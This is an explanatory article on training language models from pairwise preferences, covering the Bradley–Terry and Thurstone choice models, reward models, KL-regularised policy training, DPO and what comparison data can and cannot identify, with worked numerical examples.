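# Training language models on pairwise preferences, and extending the method to ranking systems

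## Comparing two responses and training on the choice

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. A person, or another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then changes the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it produces more responses like the chosen ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

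The statistics behind pairwise preference training date from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that things under comparison have positions on a hidden scale and that random noise disturbs each judgement. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) set out the usual modern form, in which the noise follows a bell curve. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model that uses a logistic curve instead, and most preference training still uses their formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, one network learned from their choices to output a reward (a number for how good the behaviour is), and a second network learned to maximise that reward.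 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions of almost any kind, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), known as DPO, showed how to drop the separate reward network and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

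### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A response is one complete output, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

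$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A response might consist of the word "Yes" and the marker that ends the response. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 as the first token, and the end marker has probability 0.5 after it, the response has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rest of the 0.6 is the probability of longer responses that begin with "Yes". Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because the product for a response of several hundred tokens is too small to handle easily. Here the sum is −0.511 − 0.693 = −1.204, which is the natural logarithm of 0.3.

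A language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Preference training changes the policy. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the combined probability of the others.

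Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before preference training. The most probable response is then the worst one, and the average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Training should move probability from A towards C, but nobody observes the rewards. People only choose between responses, and their choices depend on differences in reward, so rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would describe the same preferences.

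### What a comparison contains

A pairwise comparison is a record of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between the outputs of different models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa but adds that its information may be out of date. The record contains the user's choice but not the reason for it. The user might have chosen based on the name, the caveat or just the fuller sentence, and a training program has to infer which from many other pairs.

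Projects differ in how they collect and use comparisons. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which they stored as half a vote for each side, and dropped pairs that people could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues saved labour by asking people to rank four to nine responses at once, then splitting each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of C over B over A yields three pairs, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training.

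### Why people compare instead of rating

Comparing two items directly can order them more accurately than rating each one, even though ratings can hold more information. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two, and anyone who has scores can sort them to get the comparisons. Shah and colleagues tested both methods on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with seven tasks and 100 people for each. Some people estimated a number for every item, while others only said which of two items had the larger number. For the areas of circles, direct comparison put 6% of pairs in the wrong order and sorted estimates 18%. The error rates were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 40% and 46% for spelling mistakes in a paragraph. Comparing took less time in all seven tasks. The likely explanation is that people compare items without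 first scoring each one in their heads. Raters also use scales differently, and one person's standard can drift during an afternoon.

Judging circles is very different from judging essays, though. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. In their simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from the true scores, which varied widely in scale. In Atari games, neither was consistently better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, where the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating. Agreement among the experts, on a measure from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The researchers still needed some of the ratings, because comparisons alone give an order with no fixed scale.

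A single comparison is still unreliable. In the summary project of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed on 73% of pairs, and the InstructGPT labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed on 72.6%. Random choices would agree on 50%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements three days later and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the results fit the idea that close calls are mostly noise.

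Comparison also has problems that more careful labelers would not fix. Seeing two responses side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that this magnifies unimportant differences such as tone. The dataset also records which response was preferred but not by how much, so "B over A" and "C over A" look alike even if C's improvement over A is twice as large as B's.

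Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that if the data record only which response won, and not by how much, no algorithm can always find the model its developer would like best. Training usually improves some prompts at the expense of others, and a dataset that counts removing dangerous medical advice and fixing a typo as one win each cannot settle which matters more. Choice frequencies do not reliably show the size of an improvement either, although the standard reply is that they do, because people choose a much better response more often than a slightly better one. Nearly everyone would pick both the safe medical advice and the text without the typo, so the frequencies would be about the same. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, which is too few to measure how often people prefer one response to the other.

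Their remedy is to ask labelers how much they would pay for the better response. They collected answers for over 25,000 pairs, and the question added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, though part of that gap may be due to units, since choices alone don't provide a scale of money. The objection seems right for trade-offs between prompts, but the order of the responses is enough to find the best response to one prompt.

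### Demonstrations, checkable answers and leaderboards

The older way to teach a language model is to have people write good responses and to raise the probability of each token in them. Stiennon and colleagues object that this treats an invented fact and an unlucky choice of synonym as the same kind of error, and that it also raises the probability of poor demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Comparisons also let people teach behaviour that they can recognise but can't demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues got a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of training, without writing a formula for a backflip.

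People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. Part of this advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. In practice, developers use both kinds. InstructGPT learned first from demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts and then from comparisons on about 33,000.

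For some tasks, a program can assign the reward without any human judgement of the output. It can check the final number of an arithmetic problem against an answer key, or run a piece of code against tests. Liu and colleagues list this as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The algorithm that updates the weights may be the same one that RLHF uses, but the reward comes from a different source. A summary or a letter of condolence has no answer key, so its reward has to come from people's choices.

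Leaderboards are easy to confuse with preference training because they start from the same kind of data. On LM Arena, people compare the outputs of two models, and the site computes one score per model from the results without changing any model's weights. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) lists these uses of the same pairs: training a reward model, optimizing a policy, computing a win rate and ranking systems. These uses pose different statistical problems. A leaderboard ranks a fixed list of models, as Liu and colleagues point out, while training needs a reward for any response to any prompt, including responses that did not exist when people made the comparisons.

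### Two senses of "parametric"

A parametric statistical method describes the data by a formula with a fixed set of adjustable numbers. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard has one such number per model, and fitting it means finding the numbers that make the observed choices most probable. For responses, the simplest formula in Liu and colleagues is $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features that a language model computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and $\eta$ is the list of weights to be fitted. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) rank models without such a formula, which they argue can bias the ranking if it is wrong. They instead use quantities such as the average chance of winning a comparison. The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*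 describe another option, the Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution over whole reward functions.

Language-model researchers also use "parametric" for whatever a network stores in its weights (its parameters), as opposed to text in the prompt. An instruction such as "answer briefly" works only while it is in the prompt, but a change in the weights affects every later conversation, even where the change is unwanted.

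A result from Ouyang and colleagues bears on this second sense. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt prefix full of examples. That prefix had won a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. So a good prompt recovered part of the gain, but training the weights gave more. It is harder to tell how much of the rest came from training on comparisons, since InstructGPT had learned from demonstrations too.

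### Two routes, and a measure of how far the policy has moved

Two main methods train a language model on pairwise comparisons. The first fits a reward model, a network that outputs a reward for a prompt and a response, and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-reward responses more probable. The second, DPO, applies a classification loss directly to the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

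Both routes keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and hold the policy near it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Suppose training changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The logarithms of the ratios are −0.511 for A, 0 for B and 0.693 for C, so the divergence is 0.3 × (−0.511) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.124. It would be zero if the probabilities hadn't changed. The order of the two distributions also matters, and swapping them gives 0.117.

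The average reward has risen from 0.7 to 1.1. A policy that always produced C would have an average reward of 2, at a divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.609. There would be little reason to stop short of that policy if we knew the true rewards, but a reward model estimates them from noisy choices and is least reliable on responses unlike the ones people compared. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a KL penalty, scaled by a coefficient, beta, from the reward. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response.

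## The Bradley–Terry model of choice

The Bradley–Terry model converts rewards into chances of winning a comparison. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

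Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, B beats A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. C beats B with the same probability, because their rewards also differ by 1, and C beats A with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

The model is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds of one response over another are $e$ raised to the reward gap, so adding gaps multiplies the odds. The odds are 2.72 for B over A and 2.72 for C over B, so they are 7.39 for C over A, or a chance of 0.88. The model therefore assumes that how often B beats A and how often C beats B fully determine how often C beats A, which is a strong assumption about people.

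### Fitting rewards to choices

The usual way to fit the rewards is maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i} \ln \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $y_i^w$ is the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^l$ the rejected one. A single comparison adds 0.693 to the loss if the two rewards are equal, 0.127 if the preferred response is ahead by 2, and 2.127 if it is behind by 2.

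Write $p$ for the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. The slope of $\ln\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y^w)} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y^l)} = 1-p$$

A step of gradient descent therefore raises the preferred response's reward in proportion to $1-p$, the observed outcome (1, a win) minus the predicted one, and lowers the rejected response's reward by the same amount. According to Stanford's slides, chess's Elo rating system makes the same adjustment after every game.

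Suppose people compare each pair of A, B and C equally often, many times, and choose with the probabilities above. Fitting starts with all three rewards at 0, so the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. The observed frequencies exceed that by 0.231 for B over A, 0.381 for C over A and 0.231 for C over B. C gains from both of its pairs, for a total of 0.612, and A loses the same amount. B gains 0.231 against A and loses 0.231 against C, so its reward stays at 0. With a step size of 1 and each pair counted once, the rewards become −0.612, 0 and 0.612. The model now predicts 0.65 for neighbours and 0.77 for C over A. The errors are smaller, so a second step moves the outer rewards only to ±0.803. The steps keep shrinking as the rewards approach −1, 0 and 1.

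Easy pairs contribute little to training because the model already predicts their outcomes with high probability. If it gives C a 0.99 chance of beating a very poor response, another win for C moves each reward by only 0.01 of a full step. A loss would move each reward by 0.99 of a step, but such losses are rare. A standard measure of how much information one comparison provides about the size of a reward gap is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even match, 0.105 for C against A, and 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$. This suggests spending the labeling budget on pairs whose outcomes are uncertain.

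Evenly matched responses make useful training pairs only if they differ in substance. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, observe that choices between samples of similar quality approach a coin toss and add little information. Their formula multiplies $p(1-p)$ by how strongly the reward gap responds to a change in the parameters. For two near-copies of the same text, hardly any change in the weights would move their rewards apart, so the product is close to zero even though $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum.

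### Adding a constant changes nothing

The fit above ended at −1, 0 and 1, although the true rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Nothing has gone wrong. For any constant $c(x)$,

$$\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y')+c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

so the chances, the loss and the gradient are all the same. The constant can also be different for every prompt, because people only ever compare responses to the same one.

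Rewards therefore can't be compared across prompts. If C has a reward of 2 and the best response to some other prompt has a reward of 11, we can't conclude that the second prompt got the better answer, because subtracting 50 from every reward for that prompt would fit the same choices equally well. The comparisons also give no basis for a rule that blocks any response with a reward below 5. The offset between a reward model's outputs for two prompts comes from the network and how it was initialised and trained, even though the numbers look comparable. Liu and colleagues recommend either fixing the offset by convention, such as making the rewards for each prompt average zero, or reading only the order and the gaps within each prompt. The ambiguity doesn't affect policy training, at least in principle, because adding a constant to a prompt's rewards changes every policy's average reward by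 the same amount.

### One reward per response

The model first assumes that each response has a single reward, whatever it is compared with and whoever is judging. Cycles, in which people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, contradict this assumption, and disagreement between people can too. The assumption can also fail when the order is consistent. Suppose B beats A, C beats B and C beats A, each with a probability of about 0.73, which is odds of 2.72. Under the model, the odds of C over A should equal the odds of B over A multiplied by the odds of C over B, which is 7.39. The actual odds are 2.72, so no three rewards fit.

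Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what training does with data of this kind. They begin with the data and leave rewards aside. For a given prompt, let $q(y,y')$ be the probability of a record in which $y$ is the preferred and $y'$ the rejected response. Their conditional preference distribution is the share of the records on a pair in which $y$ wins:

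$$\omega(y \succ y') = \frac{q(y,y')}{q(y,y') + q(y',y)}$$

With 73 records of B over A and 27 of A over B, it is 0.73. This quantity exists for any dataset, whether or not anybody had a hidden scale in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model reproduces it exactly if and only if each prompt has a positive function $h$ such that, for every pair that appears in the data,

$$\frac{q(y,y')}{q(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

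The reward is then the logarithm of $h$.

This ratio is hard to check directly, but a Bradley–Terry model always fits if the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws for a given prompt, from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then $\ln\,(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x))$. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write every preferred response and a weak model every rejected one. Suppose the strong model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the weak one produces each a third of the time. The rewards are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69, which are the true rewards minus a constant. However, no one has judged these responses. The reward measures how much more often the strong model writes a response than the weak one does, so a stock phrase that the strong model overuses would raise it just as a correct fact would.

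Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence as a diagnostic, and warn that the model may not suit data in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one. This seems too strict, because independence is sufficient for the model to fit but not necessary. Their converse result is only that whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits, some independent dataset would have the same choice probabilities. Ordinary human comparisons of A, B and C are dependent, since no record has A as both the preferred and the rejected response, yet the model fits them exactly if people choose as it assumes. So dependence is a reason to check the fit more closely, but it isn't evidence that the fit is bad.

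The Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence from the true choice probabilities to the model's, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. When no rewards fit the true probabilities exactly, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them by this measure, which is called their KL projection.

The fitted rewards depend on how often people compare each pair. In the example where people prefer B to A, C to B and C to A with probability 0.73 each, comparing the three pairs equally often gives A, B and C rewards of −0.68, 0 and 0.68. These put C over A at 0.80 (too high) and the other two pairs at 0.66 (too low). If people compare C with A ten times as often as the other pairs, the rewards become −0.53, 0 and 0.53, and C over A drops to 0.74. The gaps between rewards shrink by almost a quarter, although people's preferences are the same.

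To test the projection result, the researchers generated synthetic choices from a Bradley–Terry model, then distorted them so that no such model fitted but the nearest one stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned rewards was 0.10 on the original choices and 0.07 on the distorted ones, so both fits were approaching the same target. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the original choices and 6.6 on the distorted ones, and some of the second error would remain with unlimited data. The experiment supports the projection result, but it doesn't show how far real preferences pull the learned rewards away from any we would want, because the researchers designed the distortion to leave the target unchanged.

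### Logistic noise

The second premise, given in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), is that the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution, centred on the true difference in reward and with a scale of one. One way to derive this is to add an independent random disturbance to each response's reward. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve from the statistics of extreme values, their difference is logistic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this derivation to train models to choose with a set attitude to risk, and notes that the scale of the noise cannot be separated from the strength of preference.

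The unit of reward therefore depends on how noisy the labelers' choices are. If more careful labelers had half as much noise, they would choose B over A 88% of the time instead of 73%, and the fitted gap would be 2 instead of 1 for the same two texts. Without any noise, the size of the gap could not be measured, since a response that always wins could be ahead by any amount. Jourdan and colleagues prove that noise-free choices can nevertheless make the estimation error shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for noisy choices, so that ten times the precision requires ten times the data instead of a hundred times. In their setting, however, the parameter that determines preferences also determines the distribution of the samples, and each choice rules out some of its possible values.

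Thurstone's model replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.62$, the two models agree at a gap of 1. At a gap of 2, the stronger response wins with probability 0.89 under Thurstone's model and 0.88 under Bradley–Terry, and it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. The models differ mainly in how often the weaker response wins at large gaps. At a gap of 5, it wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone.

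The difference between the logistic and normal curves affects training mainly through pairs that the model gets badly wrong, many of which will be labeling errors. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats the two models as cases of one loss, the negative logarithm of the noise curve at a scaled gap. When the preferred response scores 10 below the other, the logistic loss is 10 and the normal loss is about 22. Beyond that point, the logistic loss grows roughly linearly, with a slope that never exceeds 1, while the normal loss grows with the square of the gap and its slope has no limit. One mislabeled pair can therefore distort a Thurstone fit much more than a Bradley–Terry fit.

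*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a system that matches users with language models, uses the normal curve because it combines neatly with Gaussian processes and gives well-calibrated estimates of uncertainty. It also argues that Bradley–Terry methods mainly produce single best estimates. People do mainly use them this way, but the formula doesn't require it. Stanford's slides compute uncertainty for Bradley–Terry rewards too, by random sampling or by an approximation around the best fit.

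For many statistical models, using the wrong curve should not change the order of the estimates. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), which estimates the abilities of language models from their answers to test questions, cites a 1989 result from classical statistics that the wrong curve typically multiplies all the estimates by the same unknown constant.

In two experiments, assuming a logistic curve seemed to do more harm. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) generated choices from the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right, and trained on 1,000 pairs at a time. DPO, which assumes a single logistic curve, did well when the shift was zero and deteriorated as it grew. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), most methods that assumed a logistic curve did significantly worse when the true relation was a straight line. But both studies used curves much further from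 the logistic than Thurstone's is. With a shift of 1, the averaged curve gives a chance of only 56% at a gap of 0.5 and 94% at a gap of 1.5, as if people barely noticed small differences. Both studies also evaluated the trained policy, which depends on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order. For ordinary preference data, then, the choice between Bradley and Terry's curve and Thurstone's probably matters little. A threshold below which people don't notice differences would be a bigger concern.

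### Enough links between the comparisons

The last premise is about which pairs people compare. Suppose there are two more responses to the same prompt, D and E, and E beats D 73% of the time, but no one ever compares either with A, B or C. Rewards of 0 and 1 for D and E then have the same loss as rewards of 5 and 6, even though D has a 0.12 probability of beating C under the first set of rewards and 0.95 under the second. No number of additional comparisons within the two groups would help to decide between the two sets of rewards.

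A few comparisons between the groups would let us estimate the offset. If C and D are evenly matched, four comparisons between them estimate it with a standard error of about 1, and a hundred reduce that error to 0.2. All six cross-group pairs share this error, however precisely we know the differences within each group.

Software will usually print an answer anyway, which can be misleading. A common way to reduce overfitting is to penalize the squares of the rewards. Among equally good fits, this penalty selects the one in which each group's rewards average zero. The penalty alone would then place D between A and B.

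A reward model is not quite in this position, because it computes rewards from features of the text and can carry over what it learned about A, B and C to D and E. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that covers this case:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\,[f-g]}$$

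Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of reward functions that the model can represent, and $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between $f$ and $g$ about the gaps in the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of $f - g$ over the responses on which the developer will use the model, taken within each prompt and then averaged. A low value means that two reward functions can assign nearly the same gaps to the training pairs but still disagree about the responses on which the model will be used. For the two separate groups, with one free number per response, let $g$ equal $f$ plus 5 on D and E only. The numerator is then zero, so the connectivity is also zero.

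Connectivity limits how accurately training can estimate the gaps. Whether the order comes out right depends also on the margin, the size of the true gap, because an error smaller than the gap cannot reverse it. Their bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order, combines the two:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda}\right]$$

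where $r^*$ is the true reward, $D$ is a constant and Comp is a term that grows with the flexibility of the reward function and shrinks with more data. The bound holds with high probability if the model can represent the true reward.

A larger gap between two responses makes it easier to tell which is better, but each comparison gives less information about the gap's size. One comparison at a gap of 0.2 gives more than twice as much information about the size as one at a gap of 2. However, identifying the better response with equal confidence takes roughly forty times as many comparisons at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 2.

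The researchers tested both factors on 16 synthetic items with known rewards. When comparisons were few, spacing the rewards evenly without changing their order raised accuracy substantially, especially on the pairs that had been closest. This advantage shrank as data accumulated. They also varied how the rejected responses were chosen, from nearly always bad to nearly always good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity was associated with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved the results only when the margins were already large.

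In an experiment on real data, four simple reward models were each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, using features from a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All four were then tested on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
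| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, and both did worse than SHP despite their larger margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins come from learned rewards because the true rewards are unknown, and another reward model supplied the test labels. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test prompts were like its own. Four datasets can't establish much, but connectivity could be useful in practice. It depends on which pairs people compare, not on which response they prefer, so a developer could compute it before paying for any labels.

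## Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original layer turns the network's features for the text so far into a score for every possible next token, while the replacement turns them into a single number, the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, one common choice is to use the features at the marker that ends the response, by which point the network has processed the whole text.

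To train on a comparison, a program runs the network once on each response, with the same weights, and puts the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. The gradient adjusts every layer, including those taken from the language model. After training, the network can compute a reward for a single response.

Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already write summaries and gave the new layer random weights. If the new layer's weights started at zero, the first update would change only that layer, because the gradient reaches the earlier layers through those weights.

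A reward model's performance depends a good deal on the language model it starts from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models on the same data. On mathematics, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat those built on Llama models ten times the size, probably because Qwen was already good at mathematics. They also found that a second pass through the data sometimes helped, although developers usually stop after one to avoid overfitting.

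The overall level of the rewards is arbitrary, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs to make the human-written summaries average zero. Shifting every reward by the same amount puts the numbers in a convenient range but doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

### Responses that nobody compared

A reward model can score a new response because all responses share its weights. If $\eta$ holds the weights of the last layer and $\phi$ the features, a gradient step of size 1 on one comparison changes $\eta$ by

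$$(1-p)\,\big(\phi(x,y^w) - \phi(x,y^l)\big)$$

where $p$ is again the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The step raises the reward of every response that has more of whatever features distinguished the winner.

Suppose a reward model uses two features, how well a response answers the question and how long it is. Response A has values (0, 1) and B has (1, 2). If the weights start at zero and B wins one comparison with A, the weights become (0.5, 0.5). A third response C with values (2, 2) then has a reward of 2, ahead of B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, though nobody has compared C with anything. But if we pad A until its values are (0, 3), its reward also rises to 1.5, the same as B's. We can't tell from this comparison whether B won because of its answer or its length. To separate the two, we would need other pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one.

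### Whether the Bradley–Terry loss is necessary

Leaderboards and reward models use the same formula with very different amounts of data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. A preference dataset usually compares each response only once, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate rewards would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. Reward modeling therefore works only if a network can learn how reward depends on features.

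Sun and colleagues prove that it can, given enough data. They assume that the features are fixed, that the true reward is a smooth function of them, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The error in the predicted choice probabilities, measured by a capped version of the KL divergence, then shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-\kappa/(\kappa+d)}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, and $\kappa$ a number that is larger for smoother rewards. The corresponding bound on errors in reward gaps contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is another reason to compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

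The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but the rate is much too slow to explain why it works in practice. With $\kappa = 4$ and 10 features, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. With the 4,096 features of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it takes about $10^{308}$ times as much. Real rewards presumably depend on a small number of combinations of features, or have some other structure that the theorem doesn't use.

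A reward model needs only to put responses in the right order for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Policy training in general also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always produces B has the same average reward as one that produces A and C half the time each. Changing C's reward to 100 keeps the order the same but raises the second policy's average to 50, while the first policy's average stays at 1.

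One alternative to Bradley–Terry is an ordinary classifier. It splits each comparison into two examples, labels the preferred response "win" and the rejected one "loss", and learns to predict the label from a single response. The log-odds of a win serve as the reward. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and people compare each pair equally often and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The three responses then win 19%, 50% and 81% of their comparisons, so the classifier's rewards are −1.42, 0 and 1.42. These are in the right order, but the gaps between them are too large.

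The classifier ranks responses incorrectly when their opponents differ in strength. Suppose people compare B only with C, and B wins 27% of the time, while they compare A only with a response whose reward is −2, and A wins 88% of the time. The classifier will wrongly give A a higher reward than B. The Bradley–Terry loss can account for the opponent's strength if shared features or other comparisons link the pairs.

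In more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, the classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that. Stiennon and colleagues observed 73% agreement between people, which is the rate expected if each person independently mislabels 16% of pairs. However, the labels in these runs came from an existing reward model, with added noise, rather than from people. The same model was also used to judge the results of best-of-500 sampling. The pairs were mostly random samples from one language model, which favors the classifier.

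Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were very similar. I am cautious about this result because the labeling model's offsets between prompts are arbitrary. It is also unclear what a person would mean by preferring a soup recipe to a geometry proof.

### Writing a judgment before choosing

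A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. This can help when the quality of a response isn't obvious from a single reading. In an example from *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025), the model assesses two attempts to simplify √242. It works out the answer, 11√2, and rejects the response that gave 22.

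Some generative reward models read both responses together and pick the better one, while others assess and score each response separately. The training data contain people's choices but no assessments, so developers often have the model write an assessment and a verdict, then use reinforcement learning to make that text more probable if the verdict matches the human choice. Feng and colleagues object that this gives the same weight to pairs the model already reliably gets right as to pairs it still gets wrong.

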